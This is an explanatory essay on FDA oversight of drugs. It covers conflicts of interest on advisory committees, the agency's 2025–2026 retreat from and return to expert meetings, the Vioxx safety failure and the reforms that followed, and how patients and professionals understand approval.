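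Some patient and consumer representatives on FDA advisory committees have ties to organisations that take money from drug companies. *Patient and Consumer Reps on FDA Advisory Committees Frequently Tied to Pharma-Funded Groups* (Millman, 2026) describes a study of nearly 240 voting meetings of 12 committees between 2013 and 2022. At almost 40% of the meetings, at least one patient or consumer representative had active ties to an advocacy group that drugmakers funded. At 11%, the group had received money from the company whose product was under review. The ties often went undisclosed, and the FDA has no way to publish them even when it knows about them.

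The study shows that opportunities for influence were common, but it doesn't show that companies bought votes. On average, only one patient and one consumer representative attended each meeting, so they could change a close result but rarely a lopsided one. Viewers may also give a patient's testimony special weight because they assume the patient has no financial stake, and they can't correct for an undisclosed tie to a company.

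Excluding everyone with a tie, though, would deprive committees of expertise. A small study of 16 meetings found that members who needed waivers had published slightly more and were somewhat more experienced. For a rare disease, the few people who understand it may be those who ran the company's trials. Publishing the ties would let outsiders discount a vote while the committee kept the expertise.

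### Fewer meetings and a partial return

The meetings had become less common well before the disputes of 2025, falling from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. According to Daval and Kesselheim, committees reviewed 59% of the new drugs approved in 2011 but only 6% of those approved in 2021. So for most new drugs, the public doesn't hear from outside experts before the verdict.

In February 2024 FDA officials were still defending committee votes because they made members' views clear (Eglovitch, 2024, *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes*). The agency's leaders took a different view in 2025. In April Makary, then the commissioner, restricted drug company employees from serving on committees, saying he wanted to restore the integrity of drug review. In September George Tidmarsh, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from meetings on individual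 drugs. KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* quotes him as saying, "I don't think they're needed".

Tidmarsh considered the committees redundant and said that they required a great deal of work from companies and the agency. He has a point about the workload. A congressional subcommittee had earlier urged the FDA to rely mainly on its own staff and consult outsiders only on exceptionally difficult questions, according to a history from National Academies Press. If the committees existed only to supply knowledge, an agency with enough specialists might need few of them.

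But advisory committees can also show the public that outside experts have checked the agency's reasoning. In Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA moves to cut expert panel input on new drugs*, Robert Califf, a former commissioner, replies that FDA staff benefit from hearing other experts before they decide, and that the public should be able to understand the different views. Tidmarsh soon backed down, and BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms* reports the agency's position that it would decide case by case whether to hold a meeting. Tidmarsh resigned in November.

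In practice, meetings about particular drugs stopped for nine months after July 2025. At that month's meeting, advisers voted 10–1 that companies had not shown that the antipsychotic Rexulti worked for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the agency later rejected the application. Consultants interviewed by McKenzie's colleague Tristan Manalac blamed the gap on staff shortages, the stricter rules on industry ties, the agency's preference for deciding without outside advice, and constant changes of leadership (the drug centre had five heads in sixteen months).

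Meanwhile the FDA tried another format, the invited "expert panel", including one on antidepressants in pregnancy and another on hormone therapy for menopause. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported criticism of the panels that July. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a nonprofit research centre, told BioSpace that the organisers "didn't want any real difference of opinion". In *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees* (2025), she points out that Makary personally chose the 12 experts on the hormone panel, who recommended removing the drugs' most prominent warnings. Officials announced the removal several months later.

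The recommendation may have been right, but if an official picks people whose views he already knows, they will agree with him whether or not the evidence is good. In Goldman's calculation, their agreement leaves the odds almost unchanged. A standing committee's agreement is stronger evidence because its members could embarrass the agency by disagreeing publicly, as they did over aducanumab.

Committee meetings on drug applications resumed on 30 April 2026, when the cancer advisers opposed camizestrant and voted 7–1 for a new use of another drug, Truqap. In June the vaccine committee considered Moderna's flu vaccine, which Prasad's centre had at first refused to review. WKNO's *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine since 2023* (2026) reported that this was the first new vaccine the committee had considered since 2023. The committee supported it 9–0 in each of two votes,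 according to BioSpace's *Moderna’s mRNA flu shot wins unanimous support at FDA adcomm*. The votes gave the public the opinion of nine outsiders on a question raised in February, whether the refusal reflected a serious scientific problem.

The peptide vote that followed in July was less reassuring. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and wellness influencers had popularised several as treatments. The committee considered whether to let specialised pharmacies make four of them for individual patients, which is different from approving a drug for general sale. The FDA had restricted all four in 2023 over safety concerns. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, reports that a narrow majority supported each one, although nobody had rigorously tested them for the proposed uses. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., favoured wider access.

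A headline that experts had endorsed the peptides would have misled readers. Someone who watched the meeting could have learnt that the experts were closely divided and had no good trials to discuss. Without substantial evidence, a committee can offer only opinions, so its vote should count for less than a vote on the results of a large trial.

On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national search for scientists and consumer representatives to fill vacancies on its committees. Diamantas, then the agency's acting head, praised the panels' independence and rigour, in contrast to Tidmarsh a year earlier. Two months later Sara Brenner replaced Diamantas. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that some analysts now expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. The law leaves most decisions about meetings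 to the agency's leaders, so the next leader could let the meetings lapse again.

### Publishing rejection letters instead

The agency has become more open about its rejections. In July 2025 it published about 200 of its complete response letters, and in September it promised to release new ones soon after sending them. Before this, the public usually had to rely on the company's account.

The letters have some advantages over meetings. They cost little to publish and can cover every rejection instead of a few selected cases. They also help outsiders judge whether the agency is being careful or obstructive, which newspaper readers in 1962 could not tell from the thalidomide case. If a letter cites a missing safety study, other scientists can say whether it was reasonable to require one.

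The letters have a serious gap as a substitute for committees, though, because the FDA writes one only when it declines to approve a drug. There would have been none for the approval of aducanumab. The agency also publishes its reviewers' reports on approved drugs, which can reveal disagreement among its staff. But these reports are long, technical and available only after the decision, when patients may already be taking the drug.

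A letter also gives only the agency's side. The company doesn't respond in public, outside experts don't question either party, and nobody votes. A reader who can't evaluate the science has to trust the FDA's objections, just as she has to trust its approvals. Publishing the letters and holding meetings on the most disputed drugs would serve her better than either alone. The letters would cover routine refusals, and the meetings would expose doubtful approvals while the agency could still change its mind.

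## What Vioxx showed about approved drugs that do harm

The FDA mostly uses advisory committees and rejection letters before a drug goes on sale. Once patients are taking the drug, the agency has to notice any harm it missed and then act against its own verdict. It did this slowly with Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck sold from 1999 to 2004. Some 20 million people took it, according to the record of a Senate Finance Committee hearing, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005).

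Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 leaves the stomach less protected, so long-term users can develop ulcers and bleeding. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) cites an estimate that these complications kill 16,500 Americans a year. Merck designed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to block COX-2 but not COX-1. Because blocking COX-1 also makes blood less likely to clot, there was reason to wonder whether patients on Vioxx would have more heart attacks than patients on the older drugs.

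The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. According to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers*, about 5,000 people had taken it in trials by then, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. But David Graham, a safety scientist at the agency, told senators in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that one of Merck's trials before approval had found nearly seven times the risk of heart attack on a low dose, and that the drug's first label did not mention it.

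Both accounts could be true, because a sevenfold difference in one small trial may come from a few heart attacks. The rule of three doesn't help here because people who aren't taking the drug also have heart attacks, so researchers need enough of them in both groups to compare. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 88 heart attacks across both groups to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubled risk. At the rates Merck later recorded, the trial would have to follow nearly 20,000 people for a year.

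### Twenty heart attacks against four

Merck wanted to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. Between January and July 1999, its VIGOR trial enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis in 22 countries and randomly assigned them to Vioxx or naproxen. The dose of Vioxx was twice the maximum the FDA had approved for long-term use. Half the patients were followed for nine months or more. There were 2.1 confirmed ulcers, bleeds and similar events per 100 patients per year on Vioxx, and 4.5 on naproxen.

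The patients on Vioxx also had 20 heart attacks, and those on naproxen had 4. At these rates, if 1,000 people took Vioxx for a year instead of naproxen, about 24 fewer would have a stomach event, including 8 fewer serious ones, and about 6 more would have a heart attack. Death rates were similar in the two groups. Someone with a healthy heart and a history of bleeding ulcers might reasonably accept that trade-off, but she would need to know about the heart attacks.

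The published paper made the danger look smaller. Bombardier and colleagues gave percentages instead of counts, 0.4% on Vioxx and 0.1% on naproxen, and described heart attacks as less common on naproxen. They also left out three heart attacks, all on Vioxx, so their percentages were based on 17 cases on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen. In December 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* disclosed in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two authors had known about the three cases four and a half months before publication. Someone had also deleted other data on heart and circulation problems from the manuscript two days before it was first submitted.

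The missing cases mattered most for patients without known heart disease. Bombardier and colleagues reported a difference in heart attacks that was significant only because of the 4% of patients whose medical history meant they should have been taking aspirin. Eight of these patients had heart attacks on Vioxx and none on naproxen. Among everyone else, there were 9 on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, which could easily be chance. Restoring the three missing cases made it 12 against 4, a threefold risk, though still not quite statistically significant by itself. A doctor who relied on the paper could have concluded that Vioxx was safe for anyone with a healthy heart.

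The FDA did better than the journal on this point. It made the updated data public in 2001, which was how the journal's editors first learnt of the extra heart attacks. The editors assumed the cases had come too late for the article and left it uncorrected for four more years.

### Whether naproxen protected the heart

VIGOR had no placebo group, so the result could mean that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of the history of these drugs, explains that the VIGOR investigators suggested naproxen was protective, since it might stop blood from clotting as aspirin does. This was plausible, but if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80%, a far larger share than aspirin prevents. The cardiologist Eric Topol complains in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that doctors nevertheless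 kept hearing that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx did not harm it.

Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, and the agency's advisers discussed them in February 2001. That September, the agency warned Merck for playing down the heart risk, according to ABC News' *Fast Facts on Vioxx*. The label did not change until 11 April 2002, 22 months after Merck submitted the results. The FDA could not dictate the new wording and had to negotiate it with Merck, which kept advertising the drug. Worldwide sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003.

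Graham objected that the new text on heart attacks was not in the label's "Warnings" section, and said that doctors prescribed the high dose just as often after the change. If so, the agency's correction did not help most patients on that dose.

### A trial with a placebo group

The argument ended with a trial that Merck ran to find out whether Vioxx could prevent polyps in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) describes this trial, called APPROVe. APPROVe enrolled 2,586 people whose polyps had been removed and assigned them to take either 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day, the maximum dose for long-term use, or a placebo for three years. Outside experts checked every suspected heart attack, stroke or other clot without knowing which treatment the patient was taking.

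They confirmed such events in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. Vioxx roughly doubled the risk, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.11 times. Heart attacks made up much of the difference, with 21 on Vioxx and 9 on placebo. Ten patients died in each group. Because the comparison was with placebo, a protective effect of naproxen could not explain this result.

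The two groups' rates were similar for the first 18 months and then diverged. The investigators looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so it is less secure than the overall result. If it is real, it helps explain why shorter trials had missed the harm.

The trial ended about two months early, on the advice of an outside safety board. Merck withdrew Vioxx from sale worldwide on 30 September 2004, when about two million people were taking it. The FDA confirmed that Merck had made the decision independently and that the agency had not yet been able to study the data in as much depth as Merck had. The agency issued a public health advisory the same day.

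Topol calls the discovery happenstance, which is a little unfair because Merck had planned from the outset to monitor heart problems in APPROVe. But VIGOR's results had raised the possibility of a heart risk in 2000, and four years later nobody had completed a large trial designed mainly to test it.

The FDA's other way of finding harm was to collect reports of adverse events. This works best for injuries that are rare and strange, such as those thalidomide caused. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. Steven Galson, then acting head of the agency's drug centre, said the day after the withdrawal that it had been difficult to attribute heart attacks and strokes to Vioxx because so many Americans have them anyway, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*.

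### Estimating how many people Vioxx harmed

Graham had spent nearly three years on a study with Kaiser Permanente, a health care organisation in California. The study used Kaiser patients' medical records to compare Vioxx with Celebrex, its main competitor. Patients on high-dose Vioxx had 3.7 times the risk of a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, and those on lower doses had 1.5 times the risk. PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004) describes an FDA memo in which he estimated that Vioxx might have contributed to 27,785 such cases between 1999 and 2003.

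Two weeks after the memo appeared, Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that this estimate was far too low. He put the likely number at 88,000 to 139,000 people and thought 30 to 40% of them had died.

Both estimates use the same kind of calculation. Let N be the number of patient-years that people spent on the drug, b their yearly risk of a heart attack without it, and r the factor by which the drug multiplies that risk. Then:

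excess cases = N × b × (r − 1)

Suppose a drug is used for a million patient-years, and 1% of the patients would have had a heart attack each year without it, or 10,000 in total. If the drug raises the risk by half, it adds 5,000 heart attacks, and if it doubles the risk, it adds 10,000. Graham got the larger figures by using the risks from Merck's trials, which were about double in APPROVe and five times as high in VIGOR, instead of those from Kaiser's records.

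Each input is open to challenge. The VIGOR figure compares Vioxx with naproxen, so it is too high if naproxen protects the heart even slightly. If the danger begins only after 18 months, people who took Vioxx for a few weeks should not count. In the published version of the Kaiser study, only ten of the patients with heart attacks or sudden cardiac death had been taking high-dose Vioxx.

Galson called the estimates "irresponsible" and "junk science", according to KFF Health News' *FDA Allows Research on Painkiller Vioxx by Graham To Be Published*. Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer’s Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events* reports that Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, objected more mildly, saying that nobody could estimate the number from the available data. *The Lancet* still published the study in early 2005, with an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000.

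Gilmartin was right that the number is very uncertain, but that is no reason to assume it is small. Even the memo's figure would mean about 9,000 deaths if a third of the people it counted died, compared with 107 deaths from sulfanilamide.

### Why an agency may be slow to find against its own approval

In August 2004 Graham was preparing to tell a conference in France that doctors should stop prescribing high-dose Vioxx. By his account, the director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs suggested he change this conclusion, because the agency was "not contemplating" such a warning. That month the agency approved Vioxx for children with rheumatoid arthritis. On 22 September, eight days before the withdrawal, a senior manager in Graham's own office called his study "a scientific rumor".

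This is Graham's side of an internal dispute, but Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the hearing, described the same division of authority that Graham blamed for it. The Office of New Drugs approved drugs and also decided whether to act against them later, while the Office of Drug Safety, where Graham worked, could only advise. To get a warning, Graham had to convince the people who had approved Vioxx that they had missed something, and he said such reviewers tend to regard a drug as their own child.

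Pride may not be the only reason an agency is reluctant to withdraw a drug. On Carpenter's theory, an agency's power comes from its reputation for getting things right, and withdrawing a drug shows publicly that it made a mistake. The fee system also discouraged withdrawals, because the agency had promised to review new drugs by a deadline in return for the companies' money, but had no deadline for finding harm in drugs it had already approved.

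Some slowness is also reasonable, because reviewers who have studied data from thousands of patients have grounds for thinking a drug safe. A weak sign of danger should change their minds less than it would a newcomer's. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that a drug doubles the risk of heart attacks, and a new study then produces a result that is four times as likely if the drug is dangerous as if it isn't. They should raise their estimate to about 17%.

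A 17% chance may still be enough to act on. Graham complained that the agency treated a drug as safe until someone proved with 95% certainty that it wasn't, and he compared this to leaving an umbrella at home until the chance of rain reaches 95%. The comparison is loose, because a statistical threshold is not the probability that a drug is harmful, but his main point holds. If failing to warn about a real danger does nine times as much damage as warning about one that doesn't exist, the agency should warn whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. It might need much more certainty before withdrawing a drug, since that would take it from people who benefit.

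Grassley suggested an independent office of drug safety, and the Center for Effective Government's *Critics Diagnose Systemic Maladies of FDA* (2004) reports calls for an independent agency. Graham recalled that in the late 1970s an expert panel had recommended a separate safety operation with full regulatory powers, and that the government had not created one. In 2005 Grassley and Senator Christopher Dodd introduced a bill for a separate centre within the FDA, but Congress did not pass it.

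A separate body would probably have the opposite bias, because its staff would get credit for every harm they found and none for the patients who kept a useful drug. They would also need to know how much good a drug does, and the people who reviewed the drug know the most about that. But these objections apply more strongly to letting a safety office withdraw drugs by itself than to letting it publish its findings. Graham could not publish his Vioxx study without clearance from managers who disagreed with him, and removing that obstacle would not have required a new agency.

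### The vote of February 2005

The FDA gathered 32 advisers for three days from 16 February 2005 to discuss Vioxx and two similar Pfizer drugs, Celebrex and Bextra. The advisers decided that all three carried serious risks of heart attack and stroke and asked for "black box" warnings, the most prominent kind (Lenzer, 2005, *FDA advisers warn*). They also voted to allow sales of all three, including Vioxx, which Merck had already withdrawn.

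Many people noticed only the second part. The panel's chair, Alastair Wood, complained in VUMC News' *Signals mixed on COX-2 panel* (2005) that they had mistaken a narrow, conditional vote for a "ringing endorsement".

A week later the *New York Times* reported that ten of the advisers had recently worked for Merck, Pfizer or Novartis, which was seeking approval for a similar drug. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, had traced the ties through medical journals and other public records, according to California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties*. The totals in CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?* and California Healthline's *Grassley Requests Information on FDA’s COX-2 Inhibitor Panel’s Financial Ties to Industry* show how the two groups voted:

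| Drug | All 32 advisers (for–against sale) | The ten with ties | The other 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra | 17–13, two abstaining | 9–1 | 8–12, two abstaining |
| Vioxx | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Without the ten advisers' votes, the panel would have voted against Bextra and Vioxx. Chance is a poor explanation for how strongly the ten supported Vioxx. If the 17 votes for Vioxx had been spread at random among the 32 advisers, the probability of nine or more coming from these ten would have been about 0.6%.

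The companies' money may not have changed anyone's mind. A company is more likely to hire an expert who already thinks well of its kind of drug, and such an expert might have voted the same way unpaid. But people watching the meeting could not tell which explanation was right, and they lacked the information to try. According to CBS News, an FDA official had read out a statement clearing the members of conflicts of interest because the meeting dealt with "issues of broad applicability". The agency responded to the report by saying that it had screened them under the same strict ethics guidelines as its other advisers, the NZ Herald reported. With a vote as close as 17 to 15, the public needed to know what ties the members had, as well as that they had been screened.

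In April 2005 the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, which could also cause severe skin reactions, and to put a black box warning about heart risk on Celebrex. Vioxx never returned to the market. On Bextra, the agency sided with the 22 advisers who had no known ties.

### What happened to trust

Harris Interactive, a polling firm, asked Americans how well the FDA ensured that new prescription drugs were safe and effective. The share who gave it a good rating fell from 56% in 2004 to 36% in 2006. The Pew Research Center asked more broadly whether people had a favourable opinion of the agency. About 75% did in the late 1990s and 58% in 2010.

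The two series should not be plotted together, because a person can like the FDA and still think it does a poor job on new drugs. Neither isolates the effect of Vioxx. The agency was also facing criticism at the time over antidepressants for children, and Pew found that other federal agencies, including NASA, had lost favour too. Pew took only two readings, twelve years apart, so its figures can't show whether opinion fell further after Vioxx and then partly recovered.

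Trust in drug companies had been falling for longer. In Harris polls, the share of Americans who said the companies served their customers well fell from 79% in 1997 to 44% in 2004, mostly before Merck withdrew Vioxx. Many people already doubted what the companies said, so they had more reason to rely on the FDA.

Celebrex's share of retail sales of prescription painkillers fell from 44% in the week of December 2004 when news of its heart risk broke to 23% by the second week of February, according to CBS News. Yet Americans filled more prescriptions overall in the following years. Doctors and patients seem to have turned away from the suspect painkillers while continuing to rely on approval for almost everything else.

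Some loss of trust was warranted in O'Neill's sense, because Vioxx was evidence about how reliably the agency worked, mainly in monitoring drugs after approval. The reviewers in 1999 could not have known the results of APPROVe, but the agency had the VIGOR results for almost two years before the label changed.

### New powers after approval

Within days of the withdrawal, FDA officials were discussing better analysis of adverse event reports and possibly requiring safety trials after a drug reached the market, according to KFF Health News' *Recall of Merck Arthritis Drug Vioxx Recall Leads to New Questions*. At the time, the agency could usually only ask for such trials. If a company refused or delayed, the agency's main threat was to withdraw the drug, which was usually too drastic to be believable.

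The FDA also asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, to examine its handling of drug safety. Graham told senators to expect nothing meaningful from it, but the institute's 2006 report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, called for the FDA to have much stronger powers over drugs after approval. The institute wanted the FDA's safety office to share authority over approved drugs with the Office of New Drugs, though it did not propose a separate agency. It also recommended a six-year term for the FDA's commissioner, a fresh review of each new drug after about five years, and a special symbol on a drug's label for its first two years on sale.

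Congress adopted some of this in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. If new evidence points to a serious risk, the agency can now require a company to run a study or trial, and fine it if it doesn't. It can order a label change on a fixed timetable, so a company can no longer make negotiations last as long as they did over Vioxx. It can also restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply a dangerous drug. The law made companies register most trials publicly and post summaries of many results, which makes it harder to hide a failed trial. But Congress left approval and safety monitoring in the same centre, and it did not adopt the symbol.

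The act also required the FDA to build a system for searching medical records, with data on 25 million people by 2010 and 100 million by 2012. In this system, called Sentinel, insurers and health care organisations keep their own patients' records. The agency sends them the same program, and each runs it on its own data and returns summaries rather than individual files. A Sentinel search resembles the study that took Graham nearly three years, except that the agency can reuse the tools for the next drug.

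In one early use of Sentinel, the FDA searched records through a pilot version of the system to study dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots. After approving the drug in 2010, the agency had received many reports of serious bleeding. The agency could not tell from these reports alone whether dabigatran was worse than the older treatment, warfarin, which also causes bleeding. The search found that patients starting dabigatran did not bleed more often than patients starting warfarin.

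In the records Sentinel searches, unlike in APPROVe, doctors chose who got which drug, so patients on one drug may be sicker than those on another. Insurance records also tend to miss smoking and aspirin bought without a prescription, both of which affect the heart. Sentinel can show quickly that a danger is likely or unlikely, but a close case may still need a randomised trial.

### Whether the follow-up happens

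The power to require a study is useful only if someone finishes it. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg tracked the new drugs the FDA approved in 2008, the first full year under the new law. The agency had asked for 85 further studies of these drugs, and five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of them, or 31%. Some of the others may not have been due yet, since a long safety trial can take more than five years. Even so, patients had been taking the drugs for five years while most of the questions the FDA had raised at approval remained open. Some of these questions are never answered for a drug, as when Biogen ended its confirmatory trial of aducanumab.

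In a 2017 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Nicholas Downing and colleagues tracked the safety of 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010. The median follow-up was almost 12 years. They counted three withdrawals for safety reasons, including Bextra, along with 61 new or strengthened black box warnings and 59 other safety announcements. These affected 71 of the products, or 32%, and the first usually came about four years after approval. Products given accelerated approval, or approved close to a review deadline, had roughly twice the rate of such events. That fits the worry about hurried reviews, although difficult drugs could again explain part of the difference.

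Nearly all of the affected products stayed on sale because the agency judged that they still did more good than harm for some patients, so it would be wrong to conclude that a third of these approvals were mistakes. Approval has to be provisional because trials cannot reveal every serious risk.

A steady flow of warnings can even be a reason to trust the agency. Suppose that careful monitoring finds a new serious risk in 30% of drugs and careless monitoring finds one in 5% (invented figures). The chance that ten drugs in a row produce no warning is then about 3% with careful monitoring and 60% with careless monitoring, so ten drugs without a warning would make the odds that the monitoring is careless about 21 times higher. But people usually take a warning as news that an approved drug was dangerous rather than as a sign that monitoring works, and after Vioxx, where the company acted before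 the agency did, they had some reason to.

The Institute of Medicine's proposed symbol would have shown patients which drugs were newly approved. Britain already puts a black triangle on the product information for new medicines that need extra monitoring. In the United States, a drug that went on sale last week and one that millions of people have taken for twenty years are both called "FDA approved."

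## What the public takes approval to mean and how far it trusts it

A patient may misunderstand the phrase "FDA approved" and still make a sensible choice, or understand it and not believe the agency. So researchers need to measure separately what people know about approval, whether they trust the FDA, and whether an approval changes what they do. They have studied understanding mainly with ordinary drugs and behaviour mainly with the COVID-19 vaccines, and polls on trust seldom mention drugs.

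### What people think approval means

In 2011 Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin, medical researchers at Dartmouth College, published an online experiment with 2,944 American adults. According to Global Family Doctor's *Communicating uncertainties about prescription drugs to the public*, 39% believed the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% believed it approves only drugs without serious side effects. Both beliefs are wrong. The FDA approves drugs with small effects, and it approves drugs with serious side effects if it thinks the benefits outweigh them.

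The participants also chose between two cholesterol drugs. The FDA had approved one because it lowered cholesterol, a surrogate endpoint, and the other because it reduced heart attacks. Among participants who got no explanation, 59% chose the drug that reduced heart attacks, compared with 71% of those who first read that improving a surrogate does not always improve patients' outcomes.

A second choice was between two heartburn drugs, one newly approved and one approved eight years earlier. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes them as equally effective. Only 34% of the people who got no explanation picked the older drug, so most seem to have counted newness as an advantage. Among people who had read that it takes time to establish a new drug's safety, 53% picked the older one. Some participants also got direct advice to ask for the drug with the longer record, but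 they chose no differently from those who got the explanation alone, so people could work out what to do once they had the relevant fact. But these were imaginary choices, made moments after reading the explanation, and nearly half the informed participants still preferred the new drug.

Patients rarely get this kind of help. Schwartz and Woloshin found that only 13% of the drug advertisements they analysed in popular magazines gave any figures on benefit. An advertisement for Lipitor claimed that it cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half", which meant a fall from 2.8% to 1.5% over four years. Even the label, which the company writes and the FDA approves, may omit the size of the benefit. The label for Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors add to antidepressants, said only that it worked better than a placebo. In the trials, patients on Abilify improved by an average of three points more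 on a 60-point scale than those on a placebo, and an extra 21% of them developed akathisia, a severe restlessness. The FDA publishes these numbers in its reviews, which typically run to hundreds of pages.

Schwartz and Woloshin proposed a one-page table, the Drug Facts Box, showing how often each outcome occurs with and without the drug. In a randomised trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw advertisements with a box chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw standard advertisements. Schwartz and Woloshin disclosed a conflict of interest, as they held shares in a company they had founded, but their enthusiasm is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Congress and the FDA's advisers on communication asked the agency to consider the boxes. The agency replied that it needed another three to five years to study them.

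Professionals also misread approval. For *Pharmacists’ Knowledge and Perceptions of FDA Approval Standards and the Breakthrough Therapy* (2022), Herink, Johnston and colleagues emailed 2,361 clinical pharmacists in 2019 and analysed 226 replies, a response rate of 9.6%. Of the respondents, 91% knew that approval means the benefits outweigh the harms, but 42% wrongly thought it also means that a drug is as effective as others for the same condition. When asked what a drug must have to be approved, 83% chose a statistically significant result, a clinically significant one (large enough to matter to patients), or both, but the researchers considered neither necessary.

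That marking is a little harsh. No law makes statistical significance a condition of approval, but the FDA usually judges trials against a significance threshold, so the 24% who chose this answer alone were describing normal practice. The 59% who thought a drug must have a clinically significant result made a more serious mistake. Schwartz and Woloshin give the counterexample of Rozerem, a sleeping pill that the FDA approved although the leader of its review team considered the effect "of marginal clinical significance". The survey drew too few replies for any of these percentages to be a reliable estimate for pharmacists in general, and those who replied may well know more about drug approval than those who didn't.

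In an earlier survey that asked the same three questions about approval, only 27% of physicians got at least two right, compared with 58% of the pharmacists. Two of the questions were true or false and the third had four options, so someone guessing at random would get two or more right 37.5% of the time. The physicians did worse than that, which can happen only if many of them share a false belief, probably that the FDA's standard is higher than it is. Patients rely on their doctors to interpret approval, so a doctor who overrates it will pass the mistake on to them.

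### Speed against certainty

A patient may also know what approval means and disagree with the standard. The FDA justifies accelerated approval partly by arguing that people with serious diseases will accept less certainty to get a drug sooner. In *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty in US Cancer Drug Approvals*, Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 American women with breast cancer about this trade-off between January and April 2025. Thirteen of them had metastatic disease.

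Nearly all participants knew the FDA approves cancer drugs, but few knew it has more than one way to approve them. Many took approval to mean that a drug is safe and effective or that its benefits outweigh its risks. Others thought it meant that a drug helps most people who take it or that it is better than existing treatment, though the law requires neither.

They would accept a lot of uncertainty if they had run out of treatments, or if a drug might add ten or twenty years of life. If other drugs already worked, or the new one was likely to be only slightly better, most saw no reason to hurry. Some thought the FDA was too slow, and others thought it released drugs too soon. A few doubted that waiting would help, since no cancer treatment is guaranteed to work.

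Most new breast cancer drugs don't meet the conditions these women set. In the past two decades, the FDA approved 42 uses of 24 breast cancer drugs. Only 41% of these uses have been shown to lengthen life, by a median of 2.8 months, and 14% to improve its quality. Some of the others may also lengthen life, because a trial can end before a difference in survival appears. But a patient who would accept less certainty only for a breakthrough will often have unknowingly accepted it for a much smaller benefit.

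Thirty interviews can show how patients reason but not how common each view is. The participants volunteered through support organisations, and nearly two thirds had a college degree. Women without a degree or that kind of support may understand approval less well.

### What emergency authorisation did to people's choices

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the public received two official verdicts on the same product. In an emergency, the FDA can authorise an unapproved product if it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its benefits outweigh its risks. This standard is much lower than substantial evidence, and the agency's first uses of it in 2020 went badly.

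In March 2020 the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted, and in June it revoked the authorisation because the drug was unlikely to work. In August, on the eve of the Republican convention, it authorised plasma from recovered patients. The commissioner, Stephen Hahn, claimed that plasma would save 35 of every 100 patients. He had confused a relative difference with an absolute one, as a reader of the Lipitor advertisement might, and he apologised the next day. The real difference was a few patients in a hundred, and even that came from comparing plasma rich in antibodies with plasma that had few. Large randomised trials later found that plasma did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. In November the agency authorised the antibody treatment bamlanivimab. Herink and colleagues note that critics questioned its effectiveness and safety data well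 before new variants made it useless.

The FDA set a higher standard for vaccines, requiring large randomised trials and at least two months of follow-up for half the participants. Pfizer's vaccine met this standard in December 2020, and the agency gave it full approval on 23 August 2021, after longer follow-up.

Before any COVID-19 vaccine existed, Sarah Kreps and colleagues asked 1,971 US adults to choose between hypothetical vaccines whose features varied at random (*Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination*, 2020). People were about three percentage points less likely to choose a vaccine with emergency authorisation than one with full approval. Raising a vaccine's effectiveness from 50% to 90% made them 16 points more likely to choose it. The type of approval mattered, but much less than effectiveness. However, the researchers had told participants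 how effective each vaccine was, whereas outside an experiment people depend on the regulator's verdict to know whether such a figure is sound.

In another experiment, *Timing of COVID-19 Vaccine Approval and Endorsement by Public Figures* (2021), Bokemper, Huber and colleagues told some participants that the FDA had approved a vaccine a week before the 2020 presidential election, and others that approval came a week after. Those given the earlier date thought the vaccine was less safe and effective and were less willing to take it. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, raised confidence among supporters of both parties.

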